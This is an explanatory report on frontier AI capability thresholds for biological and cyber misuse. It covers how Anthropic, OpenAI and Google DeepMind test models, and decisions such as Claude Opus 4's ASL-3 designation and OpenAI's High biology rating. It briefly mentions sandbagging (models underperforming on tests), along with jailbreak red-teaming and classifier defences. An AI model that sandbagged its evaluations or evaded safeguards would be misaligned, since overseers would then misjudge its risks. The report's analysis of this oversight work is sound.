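# How AI developers came to declare dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, 2024 to 2026

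## What a capability threshold is and how developers test for one

A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability that obliges an AI developer to add safeguards once one of its models has it. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of the model: refusals, classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), account checks, and protection of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The leading AI companies began adopting thresholds voluntarily in 2023. Through 2024 and early 2025, they tested their new models for biological and cyber misuse and judged that none required the additional safeguards. In May 2025, they began to declare that a model had reached a threshold, or that they could no longer rule this out.

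### Why developers wrote thresholds in advance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became the third company to adopt one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of DeepMind's policy. Other companies followed, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers at least twelve companies.

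The abilities that worried these companies did not yet exist. Anthropic (2026) described its policy in retrospect as an attempt to deal with risks that were absent when the policy was written but could emerge rapidly. Similarly, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had wanted a guide for spotting progress and planning what to do as each ability appeared. A conditional rule also let a developer reserve burdensome precautions for dangerous models. But nobody had seen a model with these abilities, so developers had to describe them in vague words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" and leave later testers to decide what those words required.

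### From threat model to safeguards

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and where such people now get stuck. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, who advised that the processes require much knowledge and skill, often fail, and have one or more bottleneck steps. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic concluded that a model would add to the risk mainly through repeated help over a long period, and hardly at all by providing single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI limits its threat models to severe harm, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with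 the tools of 2021.

The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit method. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

Developers cannot test most of these abilities directly, because that would mean having a novice build a weapon. Instead they use proxy evaluations, which are tests that stand in for the harmful task. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages (idea, acquisition, growth, formulation and release) and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Other proxies measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful or stand-in task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. OpenAI gives each automated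 test an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. If the automated results leave doubt, it can order slower work such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools they have, because a determined attacker would try to do the same.

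People then judge the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the tests and weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

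How much warning a test gives depends partly on when developers run it. Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment once a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms), or once six months of improvements in methods for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. It sets alert thresholds, which are lower scores meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next assessment.

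### The thresholds of three developers

The table gives the thresholds in force when developers made the first declarations in 2025. Google DeepMind's are as of September that year. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer and level | Biological and chemical | Cyber | What the developer must do |
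|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | No threshold; continuing assessment of whether models enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Apply the ASL-3 standards, a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers |
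| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially speed up or improve the CBRN work of moderately resourced state programmes | None | Apply ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had yet to specify |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Put strong safeguards in place before release, and security controls during development |
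| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention | Find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
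| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | The minimal capabilities for severe harm through help in developing, preparing or carrying out a CBRN attack | The same, for a cyber attack | Reduce the risk of external release to an acceptable level, backed by a written safety case, and secure the weights |

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High level for biology describe nearly the same person, a novice with some technical education, but they measure help differently. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a model does not drop below the threshold merely because rival chatbots have become as useful. Anthropic's wording sets no date for the comparison. OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts and novel threats, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards even before release. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no cyber threshold, so no cyber result could put a Claude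 model over one.

Developers have kept changing the definitions. Anthropic added the threshold for state programmes only in March 2025, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The April edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for CBRN but not for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

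The revision that most affects comparisons between models came on 15 April 2025, when OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. The original had four grades: low, medium, high and critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only High and Critical and allowed the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI said the two lower grades had played no operational part in its work. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the main list, which is why its threshold covers only biology and chemistry, while Anthropic's covers all four. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that it does not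 meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

The loss of the medium grade made it harder to look back and find warnings, because a move from low to medium had shown the public that a model was getting closer to High. After April 2025, a model below High had no grade, and outsiders had to judge how close it was to the threshold from its test scores and the accompanying text.

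### What a test score can and cannot show

A proxy test measures a skill that a model would need in order to have a dangerous ability. For example, a model that can guide a novice to a working weapon must be able to explain why a laboratory procedure went wrong, among many other things. If a model cannot do this even when testers try hard to get its best performance, the developer can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability, a finding called a rule-out. A high score does not show that the model has the ability, because a novice who gets correct answers to every troubleshooting question may still fail for lack of practical skill, equipment, or the knowledge to ask the right question.

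A low score may understate what a model can do, because the testers may have missed a better prompt or someone may later build better tools for the model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It is also still researching sandbagging, where a model performs worse under test than in real use. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a four-part case to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The company had to show that it had mapped the likely threats and left no substantial one untested, and it had to produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills and had not failed because of a flaw in the test. It also had to test the model without its safety training and with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast, if only informally, whether scores would rise before the next round.

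If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In such a provisional designation, the developer applies the safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has the ability, without claiming that it does. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk. Anthropic used the provision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and kept open the option of withdrawing the protections later. OpenAI's framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the outcomes for its Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI has made such decisions. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence". In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability.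 In September it confirmed the designation, writing in *Path to Astra* that the model "meets" the threshold.

Provisional designations place the burden of doubt on the developer and on legitimate users, whose harmless requests the classifiers sometimes block. That seems right when failing to designate a dangerous model could lead to a pandemic. The date of a provisional designation marks when the developer was no longer confident that it could rule out the capability. Models may have gained the capability earlier or later, or may still lack it.

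A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. The GPT-5 card describes this happening to a test of refusals rather than capabilities. OpenAI's standard set for checking whether models refuse forbidden requests had become "relatively saturated", so the company built a harder one and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. When a capability test saturates, the developer can no longer use a low score to rule out the capability. It also can't tell how quickly models are improving, since a slightly better model and a far better one both score near the top. The developer can then write harder questions, run slower studies with human participants, or provisionally designate the model as having reached the threshold while that work continues. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as models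 approach a threshold.

### How to tell whether a crossing was foreseen

Four pieces of evidence bear on whether a designation came as a surprise:

- the last model that the developer judged to be below the threshold, and how far below;
- any explicit public warning, meaning a statement before the designation that a coming model might reach this threshold;
- the trend of scores on the same tests over successive models;
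- the lead time, from the first explicit public warning to the designation.

A crossing counts as foreseen when a developer or an outside body gave an explicit warning and the scores had been rising towards the threshold. If the scores rose and nobody remarked on it, the crossing was foreseeable but unannounced. It was a surprise if the developer had placed the previous model comfortably below the threshold, had published no warning, and had seen no rising trend in its scores. The warning has to be specific, because otherwise a company that announces great danger with every release would always count as having given notice. OpenAI's remark in April 2025 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm is a borderline case, because it gave notice but named neither a model nor a date.

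A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer about an ability that grows gradually, so the answer can change suddenly even if the ability has not. A real jump in ability should show up on many tests at once, as a much larger gain than earlier models showed. Gradual progress can look like a jump when a developer has few tests, marks them pass or fail, or runs them many months apart.

Suppose a developer tests for a biological threshold with a simulated task in five stages, all of which a model must complete without help. The model gets ten attempts, and the developer concludes that it is below the threshold if it succeeds fewer than five times. If the stages are equally hard and independent of one another, the model's chance of completing the task is its chance of passing a single stage, raised to the fifth power.

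| Model released in | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of finishing all five | Typical successes in ten attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 8% | 1 | Below |
| May | 75% | 24% | 2 | Below |
| September | 90% | 59% | 6 | Cannot rule out |

The success rate at a single stage rose by 15 points with each new model. The chance of finishing the whole task rose by 16 points and then by 35, and the verdict did not change until September. The crossing would look sudden from the verdicts alone, but someone who saw the stage scores in May could have added another 15 points and worked out that the next model would probably finish more often than not. If the developer said so publicly in May, the crossing was foreseen, with a lead time of four months. An alert threshold at two successes would have prompted the same warning. If the stage scores had instead been 60%, 62% and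 90%, the May model would have finished about 9% of the time, nothing in the record would have suggested the September result, and ability itself would have jumped.

Ten attempts is also a small number. A model whose true success rate is 59% will succeed fewer than five times in about 18% of test rounds. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold, and the developer's next model would probably appear to be a large improvement even if it were no more capable.

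## Anthropic's ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and put Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic said in its announcement that every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which mainly meant training the model to refuse weapons requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. It said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, its threshold for helping novices obtain weapons of mass destruction, but it did not claim that the model had.

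### From Claude 3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October, all at ASL-2. In an Anthropic pilot that year, eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with help from a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no uplift from Claude. But both groups did surprisingly well at the lab work, which weakened the idea that novices would fail for lack of hands-on skill. The pilot was too small, and its protocols too simple, to be conclusive either way.

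The models were improving quickly on written tests. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already passed the human baseline.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company's report on the model and its tests, the early results were so hard to interpret that the testers and an internal team that challenges their findings argued over them for several rounds before the decision. Anthropic ran two trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants averaged 24% on the grading rubric with the internet alone and 50% with a version of 3.7 Sonnet that had no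 safeguards. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%, an uplift of about 2.1× in both cases, and one employee scored 91%. Every plan contained critical mistakes, and the October version of 3.5 Sonnet had helped people about as much.

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from its ASL-3 thresholds, but in the same passage it reported a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Together, the two statements imply that Anthropic expected a large step between one model and the next, and it sped up work on classifiers at once. According to its activation report, Anthropic decided after the launch to put its next, most advanced model under stronger protections whether or not tests showed they were needed, partly to be ready in time and partly to start finding faults in the new measures. One outside reviewer wrote in *Time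 to Welcome Claude 3.7* that things looked good for now but that "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone".

### The tests of Opus 4

Anthropic tested snapshots of both new models throughout training and gave decision-makers the highest score any snapshot reached. It measured success against what people could do with the tools of 2023, much as OpenAI uses those of 2021. Although CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes, and for nuclear and radiological weapons on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish.

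The table gives the main biological scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with the 3.7 Sonnet figures from both cards.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a weapons-acquisition plan | 2.1×, or 1.53× under a revised rubric | 1.70× | 2.53× | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant additional risk |
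| Long virology task 1 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Under 0.50 rules the threshold out; over 0.80 points to ruling it in |
| Long virology task 2 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 | As for task 1 |
| VCT (virology questions with images) | Above experts | Above experts, below 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly above 3.7 Sonnet | Expert average, 22.1% |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33, later given as 18 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

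In Anthropic's uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning and research tools but without safeguards, and Anthropic gave them no hints on how to use the models. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, and all participants made critical errors. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

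The 5× threshold was out of reach because the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores from every assisted participant would have yielded only 4×. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, which seems to correspond to the 80% average score that it had registered before the 3.7 Sonnet trials as a sign of ASL-3 ability. The threshold that mattered was 2.8×, which the Opus 4 group would have reached with an average of 70%.

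Opus 4's 2.53× uplift was acceptable under the letter of Anthropic's criterion, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8× line to rule out CBRN-3. The size of the trial supports that judgement. Anthropic reported averages of 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% without it. If those margins describe the spread among about nine people in each group, the ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.5, and the true uplift could easily exceed 2.8×. For Sonnet 4 the standard error is about 0.3, and 2.8× is more than three standard errors away. If the margins are instead the uncertainty of the averages, the trial was also too small to rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had also tested an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4. It planned more work on the model but did not expect its conclusion to change.

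Deloitte revised the rubric between the two rounds, which cut 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from the 2.1× that Anthropic had published in February to 1.53×. Opus 4's result looks like a modest improvement over the February figure, but it is a much bigger improvement over the revised one. Sonnet 4's uplift was close to 3.7 Sonnet's on the revised rubric.

**Expert red-teaming.** Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards, about the difficult parts of weapons development. Their findings went into a written report, with no pass mark. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 at certain points on the way to a weapon, and found Sonnet 4 close to 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. In February, Anthropic had written that 3.7 Sonnet's errors "would have prevented real-world success". In May, it made the narrower claim that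 the new models' errors would have done so "for many actors". Several outside red-teamers who had seen earlier models fail also told Anthropic that, in their judgement, Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

The long virology tasks separated the two new models most clearly. An AI agent had to design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus, and it had to get every subtask right. Anthropic scored the first task by the best of five attempts and the second by whether any of five attempts succeeded. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on the first task. Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation, so these tests did not clear it. The improvement over 3.7 Sonnet came mostly from better sequence design.

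Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a task of this kind in the February system card, above Sonnet 4's 0.55, yet in May Anthropic ranked 3.7 Sonnet below Sonnet 4. The two scores must come from different versions of the task or different scoring methods, so nobody outside the company can use them to measure a trend.

The VCT could no longer help Anthropic rule out dangerous capabilities, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the expert average. Anthropic called the test saturated for this reason, a looser use of the word than for tests on which models score near the top. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, treats the VCT as an exception to the biology benchmarks that models have nearly maxed out. The test could still distinguish better models from worse ones.

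On Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 scored no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the October version of 3.5 Sonnet, although Anthropic warned that human grading made this test unreliable. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions on laboratory skills, Opus 4 outscored earlier Claude models and met or beat the human baseline in three of four categories. It scored well below the baseline in the fourth, reading figures. Anthropic had declared LAB-Bench saturated in February.

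In SecureBio's screening test, a model had to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would assemble correctly and evade gene-synthesis companies' order checks. Anthropic set its threshold at a single success on both requirements, against several screening methods. Every model met one requirement or the other, but none met both. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse than older models on one of the six grading criteria, and Anthropic was still investigating why.

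The results show that the model was better at carrying out long tasks, and at helping people carry them out, but did not know noticeably more about weapons. In Anthropic's threat model, help with long tasks is the main danger.

### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic said three things set Opus 4 apart: the virus acquisition tasks, the red-teaming sessions and its stronger use of tools. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold, and called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter on launch day, telling TIME that a person could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

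Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic described the model's gains over 3.7 Sonnet as real but modest. The uplift trial and the red-teamers supported this, but Sonnet 4's results on the virology tasks were inconclusive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4, because the evidence was weak and models already far exceeded experts on some of the best proxies. Applied strictly, his objection would have led to an earlier ASL-3 designation, perhaps for 3.7 Sonnet.

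Because Anthropic was applying ASL-3, its policy also required it to rule out the next level, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state programmes. This rested on three kinds of evidence:

- In unusual bioengineering problems, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet, a difference well within the margin of error. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, so both models were already far above them, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence.
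- On six computational biology tasks built with the company Faculty.ai, the models fell clearly below the rule-out line on four. On one of the others, half of the new models' outputs exceeded it. Some of the tasks turned out to have answers that a model could look up or remember, which inflated the scores.
- One expert questioned the models for two days and found Opus 4 about as capable as a 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards.

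Anthropic called its threat model for this level preliminary but judged its models to be far from the threshold. The scores give some support to the claim that they were "no closer than 3.7 Sonnet". They are weaker evidence of how far away the models were, because Anthropic had no clear threshold for the bioengineering problems, and the models could look up some of the answers to the computational tasks, for which outside partners had helped set lower and upper bounds.

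### What ASL-3 added

The new safeguards against misuse targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's defences and would let someone extract help over many steps. Anthropic did not try to stop every jailbreak, or to keep single facts such as the formula of a nerve agent out of the model's answers.

The main addition was Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users send and what the model replies. Anthropic writes out which uses are prohibited, which are legitimate but close to prohibited ones, and which are harmless. It then generates artificial examples of each and trains separate language models on them to block prohibited content in real time. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also monitored past conversations, paid people who reported jailbreaks, and had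 a procedure for retraining the classifiers when a jailbreak was found. When it reran the biology prompts from its tests of harmful requests with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer that Opus 4 had given earlier. But red-teaming had also uncovered a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it had found ways to fix.

To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees now needed a physical key, a written reason and a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. In the standard, Anthropic had expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and it counted 5.2%, including people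 in "security-adjacent" jobs. The standard did not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically.

Anthropic had kept the option of lifting the protections later. In September 2025 it was still calling the decision precautionary, and Opus 4 and its close successors were the only models with these protections. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic was also co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study of whether AI helps novices.

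According to a summary of its February 2026 policy post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now saw a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models knew enough biology to pass the readily available tests, but the evidence was too thin for a strong public case that the risk was high. The new policy replaced CBRN-3 with two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a governance research centre, Anthropic committed to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach these thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 therefore became standing practice, and the test that might have ended it for Opus 4 lost most of its purpose.

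### The dispute over changed commitments

Critics accused Anthropic of changing its promises before the launch. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and included a pledge to "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When Opus 4 came out, the policy described abilities that would call for ASL-4 but did not specify the safeguards that level would require.

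On launch day, a journalist asked Anthropic about its 2023 pledge to define the next safety level in advance. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under an October 2024 revision, the spokesperson said, the levels referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define the next one in advance. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original pledge had also covered evaluations that would give warning before a model reached ASL-4. Anthropic had disclosed the removal of the pledge in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the main list of changes.

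One reader suggested in the comments that Anthropic might not have broken its pledge, because it was only treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and so perhaps had not "reached" ASL-3. That may be a correct reading of the words, but it defeats the pledge's purpose, which was to have the next limit in place before models came near it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* offers a better defence. It explains that Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it was hard to choose safeguards for models several generations away, and had hoped to define them later. This is consistent with the 2023 pledge only until May 2025, when the definition was due.

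The October 2024 revision had already drawn mixed reactions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the ASL-3 measures against misuse for becoming less a list of requirements and more a promise to argue that the model was safe. It accepted that exact measures are hard to specify in advance, but objected that the policy now constrained Anthropic less, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still made the decisions.

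The second complaint was about timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and narrowed the range of thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its changelog.

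Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic the day after the launch of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He suspected that the definition covered a large share of the technical staff. If so, he doubted that the company could stop organised criminals either, since hackers commonly get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic had argued that stolen weights add little to the danger from amateurs seeking weapons. Greenblatt replied that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. He conceded that weaker security was not very dangerous for a model like Opus 4, but worried more about later models that could speed up AI research being protected to the same standard.

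His most serious charge, that Anthropic may have been in breach of its policy before 14 May, was an inference. He reasoned that if the security in place had met the old standard, the company would have had no reason to change the standard. He also listed innocent explanations, such as burdensome temporary measures that had met the old standard but that the company did not want to continue. Anthropic had decided months earlier to launch its next top model under ASL-3, so it had ample time to notice which requirements it would miss. This makes the late change look more like a shortfall than a clarification, but it does not establish a breach. Anthropic was applying ASL-3 by choice until it concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3, and outsiders do not know on which day it reached that conclusion.

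In the comments, one reader said the episode confirmed that such policies exist for show and that companies will revise them whenever they get in the way. Greenblatt agreed that the policy was largely toothless wherever its criteria were subjective, because the leadership would decide what was reasonable. But he thought that Anthropic's staff, and probably its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed in it, and he did not expect deliberate, clear-cut violations. Another commenter argued that financial pressure on the company would overwhelm any sincerity. When a reader asked why a company so concerned with safety would resist better security, Greenblatt answered that stricter security slows research, for example if a second person has to inspect every command that touches the weights. In a separate thread, a critic argued that the new definition could be stretched to cover employees of the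 cloud companies that host the weights, whom few readers would call insiders.

### How far the crossing was foreseen

In February 2025, about three months before the designation, Anthropic warned that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards and gave a rough likelihood. The warning was specific, though it gave no date, and Anthropic backed it with work on the safeguards.

The scores were a weaker warning. Between October 2024 and February 2025, results on the uplift trial, the VCT and the knowledge questions hardly changed, and only the year-long rise on the VCT and a middling score on the virology task suggested that the threshold was near. Opus 4 then improved on several tests at once, which looks like a real gain in ability, clearest on the long tasks. Someone who had seen only the published numbers would probably have expected another model like 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had more evidence,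 including test results it considered too sensitive to publish and red-teamers' observations of improvements in parts of the weapons process.

The February warning also influenced the outcome. Because Anthropic had already decided to launch its top model under ASL-3, it risked little by admitting that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A company without safeguards ready might have treated a score of 2.53×, below the limit of 2.8×, as a pass. Still, Anthropic kept Sonnet 4, which it released the same day, at ASL-2. This report counts the crossing as foreseen, more because of what Anthropic said in February than because of the scores it published.

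## OpenAI's High biology rating for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) described it as the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made the designation provisionally. It had warned three times since February that its models were close to High. Yet on most of its tests, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, a model OpenAI had rated below High in April.

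### Medium ratings in late 2024

Under OpenAI's original framework, a Medium rating for CBRN weapons meant a model meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat. A High rating meant it did so for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The practical difference was mostly in laboratory work, where a novice needs someone to explain why an experiment failed and an expert often does not.

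OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in August 2024. In September it gave a Medium rating to o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, because o1-preview helped trained experts plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack significantly more than Google search did. OpenAI argued that o1-preview fell short of High because creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before finishing them and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

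A reviewer on the blog Planned Obsolescence doubted that these tests could support the rating. The reviewer found no clear failure, of the kind a rule-out needs, on a task easier than helping a novice:

- On ProtocolQA, which asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, the final o1-preview scored 81%. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%.
- On a test of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers leave out), a near-final o1-preview scored 69.1% against GPT-4o's 66.7%. OpenAI gave no score for human experts.
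- On a test about planning DNA cloning, o1-preview scored 39.4%, well below the experts' 60%. But the experts had specialised software and the model did not, and the test's makers had designed it for professional research.

The complaint about software was weak, because the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools a month later and saw no clear effect on the cloning test. The complaint about tacit knowledge was stronger. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reports that the 80th-percentile PhD expert scored 63% on the tacit knowledge test. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview and even GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low, had already beaten most experts on it. So in late 2024 OpenAI was mostly relying on its belief that novices would get stuck on hands-on lab work, which its proxy tests did little to support.

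OpenAI applied the o1-preview results to the whole o1 family, and OpenAI also gave o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, a Medium rating for CBRN.

### Three warnings that High was near

The first warning came on 25 February 2025 and concerned deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, which ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI rated it Medium, but the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported that several biology tests showed OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That level of help would meet the High threshold, and OpenAI expected "models to cross this threshold in the near future". It said it was investing more in safeguards and in harder tests.

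The scores behind this warning were uneven. Without its safety training, deep research scored 62% on multiple-choice virology questions, where the average human expert scored 40%. It scored above 20% on all five stages of OpenAI's long-form questions about making a weapon, and OpenAI noted that this test was close to saturation. But OpenAI had also rewritten ProtocolQA to require short written answers instead of multiple choice, and on that version the released model scored 28%, below the median PhD scientist's 42%. The models were better at recalling or recognising answers than at working out faults for themselves.

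OpenAI repeated the warning almost word for word in April, when it released o3. Its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below High in every category. OpenAI's stated reason was that although o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, this added limited risk because they already had the expertise. OpenAI did not explain why o3 could not meaningfully help novices. A version of o3 with web browsing and no refusals scored 43% on the rewritten ProtocolQA, one percentage point above the median expert. In July OpenAI lowered that score after removing more cases where the model might have found answers online, which left every model below the median expert.

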